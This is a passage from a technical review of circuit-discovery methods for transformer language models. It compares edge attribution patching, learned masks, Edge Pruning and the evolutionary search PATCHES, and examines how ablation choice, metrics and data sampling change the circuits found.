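| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
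| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first overall, though its lead in CMD is small. It averages 0.07 over all eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.08 for EAP and 0.09 for EAP-IG with blended activations. Information flow routes did much worse and fell below random scores on IOI in Llama. Scoring whole components also did badly, because the benchmark counts each component as all its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large.

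Exact patching did best on IOI in GPT-2 Small but poorly in Qwen and on the known circuit. This is odd because EAP approximates exact patching. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the result. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The comparison leaves out ACDC, so it doesn't show whether a cumulative search would do better.

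CMD also gives little weight to the small circuits that researchers usually want, because circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range over which it averages. A method whose circuits were useless up to that size and perfect from 5% onwards would score about 0.035, almost the same as the leading methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The differences in faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues found in circuits of a few hundred edges would barely affect CMD.

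A 2025 competition used the benchmark to compare methods from outside teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on prompts that the entrants could not see. On these prompts, EAP-IG with blended inputs had a higher CPR than EAP on all eleven combinations, a clearer lead than it had in CMD. Its CPR on IOI in Gemma was 3.20, so its circuits favoured the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. Its CMD on the same task was 0.04. These two results must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.20. The method's edge scores can produce both sets, depending on which edges are kept. Keeping the edges with the most helpful effects produces circuits that strongly favour the correct answer, while keeping those with the largest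 effects in either direction produces circuits closer to the model.

Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and its best entry also used a learned mask. The second kept only edges whose effect had the same sign across resamples of the data, and balanced helpful edges against harmful ones. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

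| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Averaged scores with learned mask | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Edges with a consistent sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

The averaged scores gave the largest gains in CPR, and selecting edges with a consistent sign gave small gains in CMD. But selecting by sign did much worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09. Scoring whole paths worked in GPT-2 Small but not in Qwen. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, and did not compare how much computation each entry needed.

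## Searching whole subgraphs together, and a test against the other approaches

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge while the rest of the network is intact. A cumulative search tests each part in a network that its earlier removals have changed. A joint search runs complete candidate circuits and compares them with each other, so it never has to evaluate one component before the rest.

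A candidate takes the form of a mask $z$, a list with one entry for each component or edge. An entry of 1 keeps the part and an entry of 0 ablates it. Most joint searches minimise some version of

$$D(M, M_z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $D$ measures how far the masked model $M_z$ departs from the full model $M$, the sum is the size of the circuit, and $\lambda$ sets how much faithfulness the search will give up for a smaller circuit.

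A joint search avoids some of the problems of a cumulative search. In the network where either A alone or E and F together produce the output, a cumulative search that removes A first has to keep both E and F. A joint search can compare {A} with {E, F} and choose the smaller set. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, removing one component at a time leaves five of the six components, but a joint search can try the mask that keeps only $v_1$.

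Redundant causes are still a problem. In the four-component network with output $\max(A, B) + C \times D$, a search that optimizes only for faithfulness and small size leaves out either A or B, just as cumulative ablation does.

No search can try every mask, because even 100 components have about $10^{30}$ possible masks. Some methods adjust a single mask by gradient descent, and others sample many masks and concentrate on the regions where they find good ones.

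### Learned masks

Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so the entries of a learned mask can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during training. An entry of 0.7 passes on 70% of the clean activation plus 30% of the corrupted one. Each training step adjusts all the entries together.

In a smooth version of the network with A, E and F, the output is $a + ef - aef$. With all three entries at 0.5, the gradient is 0.75 for A and 0.25 each for E and F, so a size penalty that pushes equally on all three will tend to remove E and F and keep A. For two interchangeable components, with output $a + b - ab$, entries of 0.7 and 0.7 produce an output of 0.91 at a total size of 1.4. Entries of 0.91 and 0 produce the same output at a size of 0.91, so dropping one of the pair lowers the penalty. This agrees with a test by Conmy and colleagues, in which subnetwork probing kept only one of a network's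 two redundant heads.

Subnetwork probing began with a different question. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, wanted to know what linguistic information BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had already learned. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, or probe, on the model's activations, but the probe may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subset of BERT's own weights that could do the task with a simple output layer, and set the other weights to zero. They minimised

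$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f(x; \phi * Z), y\big) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for BERT's weights, $Z$ for the mask, $L$ for the error on a labelled example and $R$ for the expected share of mask entries above zero. Each entry is drawn at random from a distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1. Draws below 0 are set to 0 and draws above 1 are set to 1, so entries can be exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, which determine where each distribution lies.

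In finding names of people, places and organisations, the masks scored 87.9 in the trained BERT, compared with 84.8 for a probe with one hidden layer. In a BERT whose weights had all been reset, the masks scored 30.8 and the probe 53.3, so the masks were less able than the probe to create an ability that the model lacked. This did not hold for labelling parts of speech, where the masks scored slightly higher than the probe even in the reset model, with 71.5 against 69.2.

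To turn the method into a circuit search, Conmy and colleagues removed the classifier, replaced the labelled task with KL divergence from the full model, and used corrupted activations in place of zeros. Their masks covered whole components. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put a mask entry on every edge. They argued that ACDC misses interactions between edges because it tests them one at a time, and that EAP scores an edge without regard to which other edges will remain. Their objective is

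$$\min_{\mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\mathcal{G}} \,\|\, p_{\mathcal{C}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{G}|} \ge c$$

where $p_{\mathcal{G}}$ and $p_{\mathcal{C}}$ are the predictions of the full model and the circuit, and $c$ is the share of edges to remove. If $y_j$ is the clean output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its corrupted output, component $i$ reads

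$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

Every component now reads its own mixture, so the program has to store all the earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. This takes a lot of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each component its own mask entry, because they had trouble reaching small circuits with edge entries alone. At the end of training, they rounded every entry to 0 or 1.

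They tested the circuits on prompts not used in the search. The table shows results for GPT-2 Small on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, after 96.6% of the edges were removed.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

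Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance at this size. It also matched an ACDC circuit with over 2.65 times as many edges (roughly 1,050 against 400). The methods performed much more similarly on a single-template version of IOI and on choosing "he" or "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately is good enough on simple tasks.

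Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two small compiled transformers perfectly, using zero ablation as ACDC had. Its largest test was on Meta's CodeLlama-13B, which evaluated Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With only an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87%, compared with 89%. The search used 32 H100 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues say that even circuits this sparse are hard to interpret in full, and that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly while misrepresenting how the model computes it.

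Learned masks did not consistently outperform EAP in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but that benchmark gives little weight to small circuits, where Bhaskar and colleagues found the largest gains.

CircuitKIT, the software library by Seth and colleagues, includes a newer learned mask called IBCircuit. IBCircuit replaces the size penalty with an information bottleneck, which also pushes the mask towards sparsity, and it needs no corrupted prompts. Some recent methods use learning but do not search edges jointly. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours to train an agent that removes edges one at a time, then applies the agent to new behaviours without another search.

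### How PATCHES searches

Van Breda and Acar search over masks without gradients. They study NeSymReS, a 2021 transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. An encoder turns the table into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time, with each operator before the things it applies to, so $\sin(x)$ comes out as "sin" followed by "x". They search only the encoder's attention heads and MLP blocks, about 117 in total, for the ones that lead the decoder to write a particular operator.

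For each operator, van Breda and Acar generated 500 equations that the model reconstructs correctly. Every equation contains the operator but no closely related ones, so the equations for sine contain no cosines. They used 100 equations to find the circuit and 400 to test whether it generalises.

Their algorithm, PATCHES, uses an established optimisation method called the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a multivariate normal distribution with one coordinate for each component, and works in generations:

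1. Draw 40 candidate vectors from the distribution.
2. Turn each vector into a mask by removing every component whose coordinate is above 0.5.
3. Run the model with all the removed components patched, and calculate the candidate's fitness.
4. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, and adjust how widely it spreads.
5. Update the covariances, which record the coordinates that tend to rise or fall together among good candidates.

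The coordinates start near 0.5, so each component is about as likely to be in a mask as out of it. The covariances let the search capture how components combine. If good masks tend to contain one of two heads but not both, the distribution starts to produce more masks of that kind. PATCHES leaves the covariances out for the first 10 generations to keep the early candidates varied. It stops after 250 generations, having tested 10,000 masks.

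The fitness function, which the search minimises, is

$$F(C) = |C| + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\, T_i - S_i(C)\big), \qquad \lambda = 100$$

$|C|$ is the number of components in the circuit, $S_i(C)$ is its score on measure $i$, and $T_i$ is the score it needs. The measure is either the model's normalised logit score for the operator or its top-$k$ accuracy, which is the share of equations where the correct operator is among the model's $k$ most likely symbols. Van Breda and Acar use $k$ from 1 to 3. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, which is a practical reason to use an evolution strategy.

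With $\lambda$ at 100, falling short of a threshold by one percentage point adds as much to the fitness as one extra component. A circuit of 57 components that meets every threshold has a fitness of 57. One with 52 components that misses a single threshold by 0.03 has a fitness of 55, and it ranks higher because lower fitness is better. The thresholds therefore act as soft limits, and van Breda and Acar have to check the final circuit against them separately. The function also doesn't penalize a circuit for doing better than the full model, and it has no term for completeness.

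After the last generation, a pass of iterative patching removes any component the circuit does not need. Van Breda and Acar say that this pass rarely finds one to remove.

They class PATCHES as a cumulative method, along with iterative patching, because both patch many components at once. Under the definition of cumulative search used so far, only the final pass of PATCHES qualifies. Before that pass, it removes nothing permanently, so a component missing from one generation can return in the next.

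### The circuits it found

Van Breda and Acar searched for circuits for eight operators: addition, multiplication, powers, exponentials, logarithms, sine, cosine and tangent. They obtained 28 circuits by varying the type of patching and the performance measure. A circuit counted as faithful if it scored within 10 percentage points of the full model, and as complete if ablating it brought the model's score below 25%. They chose both limits empirically and treat minimality as guaranteed by the search.

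The main example, a sine circuit, has 57 components. The full model always ranked the sine operator among its top three symbols, a top-3 accuracy of 100%. Replacing all the encoder's components with averages reduced that accuracy to zero. The circuit alone restored it to 100%, and ablating the circuit brought it to zero.

By their count, 13 of the 28 circuits met all three criteria, 11 of them with mean patching. Some of the others could not have passed. Patching the entire encoder with activations from corrupted inputs still left addition among the top three symbols 99% of the time, so no circuit for addition could have met the completeness limit on this measure.

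The faithfulness formula, as van Breda and Acar state it, limits how far a circuit's accuracy can be above or below the full model's, and two of the 13 circuits exceed that limit. On the unseen logarithm equations, the circuit's first choice is correct 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the full model. This happens because the fitness function does not discourage a circuit from outperforming the model. The tangent circuit found with mean patching and the accuracy measure falls too far below the model, with 38% accuracy against the model's 50%.

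The logarithm result also exposes a weakness in the test equations, which all contain the target operator. The scores measure only how readily the model produces that operator, so a circuit that detects when a logarithm is needed would do well, but so would one that makes logarithms more likely in every equation. Van Breda and Acar also tested the circuits on equations where the full model had left the correct operator out of its top three symbols. The circuits returned it to the top three in up to 23.2% of cases. Van Breda and Acar take this as evidence that the circuits are specialised for their operators, but a general bias towards the operator would produce the same gain. Testing the circuits on equations that need a different operator could distinguish specialisation from bias.

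The circuits are also large, with 47 to 91 components, or 40% to 78% of the encoder. Van Breda and Acar suggest that the model has to spread its computation over many parts because its vocabulary has only about 20 symbols. They say that Lan and colleagues found similarly dense circuits for continuing sequences, but those circuits had only 13 to 19 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, which is at most 20% of the components even if all 12 MLP blocks are included.

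A circuit this large is still far from an explanation. Two random sets of 60 components out of 117 would share about half their members, so a moderate overlap between circuits means little. Van Breda and Acar found no sign that sine, cosine and tangent use more similar circuits than unrelated operators do.

### Compared with iterative patching

Van Breda and Acar also ran iterative patching on the same operators. This method, from Lan and colleagues, removes components in alternating sweeps. The table shows the circuits found with mean patching and the accuracy measure. Its last three columns give the share of unseen equations on which the correct operator was the first choice.

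| Operator | Components, PATCHES | Components, iterative patching | Full model | PATCHES circuit | Iterative patching circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61 | 75 | 95% | 87% | 87% |
| Exponential | 58 | 75 | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| Logarithm | 50 | 87 | 31% | 66% | 24% |
| Power | 88 | 99 | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Sine | 57 | 56 | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Tangent | 65 | 79 | 50% | 38% | 45% |

PATCHES found a smaller circuit than iterative patching in 22 of the 24 settings where both methods were run, one of the same size in another, and a larger one in the last. Its circuits averaged 66 components, compared with 83 for iterative patching. In sine, the setting where its circuit was larger, PATCHES needed one more component but had a top-3 accuracy of 100%, compared with 90% for iterative patching.

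The most convincing cases are cosine, exponentials and powers, where PATCHES was almost as accurate with 11 to 17 fewer components. The largest difference in size, for logarithms, is harder to interpret because neither circuit behaves like the model. The PATCHES circuit is far more accurate than the model, and the larger circuit fails the faithfulness test on unseen equations. For tangent, some of the reduction in size came with a loss of accuracy.

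Van Breda and Acar blame iterative patching's larger circuits on early removals that trap the search. The results are consistent with this, but PATCHES also tested many more circuits. Iterative patching on 117 components takes at most 6,903 tests, which happens if each sweep removes only one component. A more typical run, with four sweeps and about 80 components left after the first, would take about 360. With 10,000 tests, one could run iterative patching more than 25 times in different orders and keep the smallest faithful circuit. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from judging components together and how much from searching longer.

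It's also unclear how PATCHES would compare with a learned mask, since van Breda and Acar did not try one on NeSymReS. A learned mask should be easier to scale up, because the evolution strategy has to store a covariance for every pair of coordinates. That is about 7,000 numbers for the encoder's components, but 540 million for the edges of GPT-2 Small.

### Testing the rankings

Van Breda and Acar also tested a single-component patching score, which they call direct logit attribution (DLA), though it differs from standard DLA. They averaged each component's score over 100 equations, ranked the components, and restored them in that order to a fully patched encoder.

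For sine with mean patching, restoring the first 50 components did not improve performance. The circuit met the performance thresholds only when nearly the whole encoder had been restored. With patches from corrupted inputs, the score began to rise earlier, but the circuit still needed many components. Exponentials showed the same pattern. Van Breda and Acar conclude in their abstract that DLA and probing "primarily capture correlational features rather than causal ones".

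The probes provide correlational evidence. Van Breda and Acar trained classifiers to detect an operator from a single component's activations, using ten components inside each circuit and ten outside. Accuracy averaged 94% inside the main sine circuit and 93% outside it, so the classifiers could detect the operator from components that the circuit did not need. Only logarithms showed a statistically significant difference, in two of the five circuits for that operator. With 28 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two such results on average.

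A patching score comes from an intervention, so it is not correlational in this sense. A high score shows that the component affects the output in the intact model, but the score may still be a poor guide to which components work together in a small circuit.

The experiment also does not test standard DLA. All the components in the search are in the encoder, whose output reaches the logits only through the decoder, so standard DLA would give none of them a direct contribution.

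Jointly necessary components could explain the long plateau. Suppose the model can produce "sin" only if 57 particular components are all intact. If a ranking put 56 of them at the top and the last one in position 110, the procedure would restore 110 components before the score changed. A nearly perfect ranking would therefore look useless by this test.

The real encoder is unlikely to be so strict, but the PATCHES circuits suggest that it behaves somewhat like this. With mean patching, the smallest sine circuit that van Breda and Acar found had 52 components, and by their minimality criterion a circuit fails if it loses any one of its components. We therefore shouldn't expect any ranking to meet the thresholds with 50 components. A better ranking might have improved the score gradually before that point. Van Breda and Acar could have checked this by restoring the components of their own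 57-component circuit one at a time to see whether the score stayed flat for just as long, but they did not. They also don't describe a comparison with a random order, which would show whether the ranking was better than chance.

Redundancy could also contribute, because interchangeable heads can all rank near the bottom. In a separate experiment, van Breda and Acar looked for a circuit for formulas made of a single product of powers. They found that other heads could replace two of the heads in the circuit, which gave five working circuits in all.

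The size of the ranked circuit also depends on the cut-off. Van Breda and Acar used the same thresholds as for PATCHES to keep the comparison fair, but they call the choice "inherently arbitrary" and say that other thresholds could give very different sizes. They also ran the test on only two of the eight operators. Rankings of this kind can produce working circuits in other models, as Hanna and colleagues showed by using exact patching scores to find IOI circuits.

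The results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. For sine and exponentials in this encoder, adding components in order of their single-component patching scores is a poor way to build a small faithful circuit. It is unclear whether the scores themselves are uninformative or whether any procedure that restores one component at a time would have reached the same plateau.

The paper came out as a preprint in February 2026, and the University of Amsterdam's record for van Breda and Acar lists no journal. They promised to release their code on publication. As of October 2026, no reply or independent replication appears to have been published.

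## How the choice of ablation, data and metric changes the circuit

Whether a search tests components individually, in sequence or together, the researcher must first choose what replaces a removed activation, which prompts to run, and how to score the result. Changing any of these choices can produce a different circuit or a different assessment of the same circuit.

### What replaces a removed activation

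Suppose a component writes two numbers on every IOI prompt. The first is always 5 and signals that a name comes next. The second is +1 if the answer is the first name in the sentence and −1 if it is the second. On a prompt where the component writes (5, +1), the common ablations have these results:

| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | (0, 0) | That a name comes next, and which one |
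| Mean | Average over IOI prompts | (5, 0) | Which name |
| Resample | Value on another IOI prompt, chosen at random | (5, +1) or (5, −1) | Which name, with a false signal half the time |
| Counterfactual | Value on a matched prompt with the other answer | (5, −1) | Which name, with a false signal every time |

These names follow Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). Other authors, including van Breda and Acar, also use "resample" for replacements from matched prompts.

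The best ablation depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Zero ablation removes the model's tendency to predict a name, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that tendency. Replacing activations with their average over IOI prompts preserves the tendency, so the circuit only has to explain the choice between the two names. An average over general text would remove the tendency, as zero ablation does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit, because the ablation helps define the task.

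Each kind of replacement can also distort the result. The average in the table, (5, 0), is a value that the component never produces, so later components may behave unusually when they receive it. A resampled value is realistic but favours a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues found this difference in a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation in the model with an average gave 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling from other prompts gave 0%, because it pushed the model towards another athlete's sport. The circuit's discoverers had tested it with mean ablation, and its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues switched to resampling. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either method, so the circuit matters for recalling the sport.

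A mismatch between ablations also explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of two tiny compiled transformers perfectly with zero ablation but did much worse with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct edges as those the program depends on under zero ablation. Some of these edges carry information that is the same for every input, so a corrupted activation still supplies it and the search can safely drop the edge. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using corrupted activations and made all the methods ablate edges. ACDC, subnetwork probing and the head importance score all recovered these circuits perfectly.

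An ablation can fail in the opposite way, by leaving some of the behaviour intact. Van Breda and Acar checked for this in their equation-writing transformer by patching the whole encoder before they searched for circuits. The table shows how often the correct operator was still among the model's top three symbols after this patching, and the size of the circuit that their evolutionary search, PATCHES, then found with the accuracy measure.

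| Operator | Replacement activations | Top-3 accuracy, whole encoder patched | Components in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Average over training equations | 0% | 57 |
| Sine | Average over versions with other operators | 24% | 63 |
| Sine | Version with cosine instead | 70% | 69 |
| Logarithm | Average over training equations | 12% | 50 |
| Logarithm | Average over versions with other operators | 54% | 84 |
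| Logarithm | Version with an exponential instead | 33% | 70 |

Van Breda and Acar write that resample patching fails to suppress sine. This fits the cosine version better than the second row, where the figure falls from the full model's 100% to 24%. Cosine activations probably still indicate a trigonometric function, which could be enough to keep sine in the top three. In that case, a circuit can hardly meet the completeness limit, as with addition.

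Van Breda and Acar recommend mean patching, and they advise researchers to confirm that the patch suppresses the behaviour before searching for a circuit. Mean patching does better in their results partly because of the completeness limit. Patching with an average over 1,000 varied training equations removes more context than patching with a matched equation, which makes the limit easier to meet, but the resulting circuit also explains a broader behaviour.

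### Different faithfulness scores for one circuit

Even with a fixed circuit, the score depends on how the researcher isolates it. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of heads joined by particular edges, and reported that it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, they ablated only the heads outside the circuit, which left in place connections they had not described, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit instead, the circuit recovered nearly 150% of the logit difference on average. The circuit as described is therefore much less faithful than the version Wang and colleagues tested.

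The average itself can be taken in two ways. Let $F(x)$ be the circuit's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $M(x)$ the full model's. Wang and colleagues divided one average by the other, whereas Miller and colleagues prefer to average the ratios for single prompts:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right]$$

Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The first formula gives 5/5, or 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, which is 137.5%. The second is sensitive to prompts where the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, because it divides by the difference between them. Some individual IOI prompts scored above 10,000%.

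The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts with one order of names than with the other. Its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and Miller and colleagues matched the published 87% only when they used about four. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names. They found a likely reason for the small number in the public code, which divides the requested number of prompts among all the sentence templates.

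Whether a circuit appears to match the full model can depend on whether it is scored by logits or accuracy. One of the logarithm circuits that van Breda and Acar found has a normalised logit score of 0.23, within their tolerance of the full model's 0.31. But this circuit never ranks the logarithm first, while the full model does so on 31% of the equations. Van Breda and Acar recommend accuracy for explaining a model's behaviour to users, because a small change in logits may not change the symbol that the model writes.

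Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that each made a different set of choices. They recommend ablating edges when testing a circuit defined by its edges, and testing at specific token positions when the circuit specifies them. For other choices, such as whether to use mean or resample ablation, they think no option is always right.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson try to separate the harm of losing a component's information, which they call deletion, from the harm that the replacement causes, which they call spoofing. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or gives later components a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

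Their solution is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output when component A has the value $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. Li and Janson start the constant at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

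For example, suppose a component writes 1, 1, 1 and 9 on four equally common prompts, and the rest of the model outputs this value but caps it at 2. The full model's outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 2. With squared error as $L$, the ablations compare as follows:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Output | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Resample | 1 or 9 | 1 or 2 | 0.375 |
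| Optimal | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.1875 |

No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a smaller error than the last one, because the expected error of a random replacement is an average of the errors of the constants it might take, and an average cannot be below the smallest of them. Li and Janson therefore attribute any error above 0.1875 to spoofing.

In GPT-2 Small on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the loss from these three standard methods comes from the replacement value. Counterfactual ablation was the closest to optimal ablation, whose loss was 89% as large. The two methods also ranked the components in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between counterfactual and zero ablation.

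The choice of ablation has a large effect on whole circuits. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation of the excluded parts gave a KL divergence from the full model 32% lower than counterfactual ablation did, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. With the other ablations, a search could find smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less divergence than the hand-found circuit, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because a carefully studied circuit should contain the important parts. Their argument depends on the hand-found circuit being nearly right, although it failed the greedy test of completeness.

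ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) can't search with optimal ablation, because the best replacement constants depend on which other components are missing, and refitting them for every candidate would take too long. Li and Janson train the constants together with a learned mask. Fitting constants is risky when a task's answer never changes. In van Breda and Acar's sine equations, the correct symbol is always "sin", so constants fitted to those equations could produce it without any circuit. Constants can't do this on IOI because the correct name varies.

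Li and Janson recommend optimal ablation both for finding circuits and for evaluating them. The method doesn't remove spoofing completely, because any constant may carry some information to later components.

### Variation between prompts

A component's effect also depends on the prompt. Most searches average the effects over a dataset and choose the circuit from the averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat these averages as estimates from a sample and measure how much the circuit changes when the sample changes.

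They first patched every edge of GPT-2 Small separately on each IOI prompt. To compare edges of different strengths, they divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect by the absolute value of its mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. It was often around 0.5, so if an edge changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average, its effect would typically vary by about 0.1 from prompt to prompt. For EAP's gradient estimates of the same effects, the coefficient was often above 1.

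Averages over many prompts can still be fairly precise. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the average if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. Errors of this size matter most for edges near the cut-off, where a small shift in score can swap one edge for another in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on altered data to see how much the circuits changed. They used EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the bootstrap test, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. Overlap is again the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

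| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 edges. Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals, so the search uses fewer distinct prompts. The paraphrase figures are also not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task.

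Settings made an even larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants. On Greater-Than, two configurations found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on error alone. Low overlap is weaker evidence of competing explanations on the other two tasks, because those circuits failed on most prompts. The IOI circuits, which had just 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and the agreement circuits on at least 73%.

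The circuits also depended on the strength of the corruption. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 Small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on bootstrap samples and reporting the circuits' average overlap and how much their error varies. They also advise justifying the settings, testing alternatives and varying the corruption. Their experiments cover only EAP and its variants and so do not show how much the circuits found by a cumulative search would vary.

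### Different circuits that pass the same tests

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on cumulative search. They asked whether two different circuits for a task mean that the model performs it in two ways. In their main task, copying, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target.

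Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a control set that mixed words from all four. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeating each search on three separately generated datasets, which gave 75 circuits.

Circuits overlapped less between bands than within the same band, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by the circuits of all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others.

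| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The edges that looked specialised helped almost as much on words from other bands. They were also unstable, with 87% to 93% appearing in only one of the three searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

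In the paper's interpretation, the many different subgraphs that ACDC returns all carry out the same copying procedure, which relies on previous token heads and induction heads. The connections behind this procedure appeared in nearly all the circuits. When several other edges can each do the same job, slight differences in the data can change which of them ACDC keeps. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on the same band, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other searches' test data as on its own.

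These different circuits all passed the usual tests. In the four larger models, each kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own data. Removing any one of the 75 circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. All of them passed the simplified test of completeness, even though each lacked edges that others contained. Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss an earlier 2025 study by Méloux and others, which found many error-free circuits in very small networks trained on logical functions.

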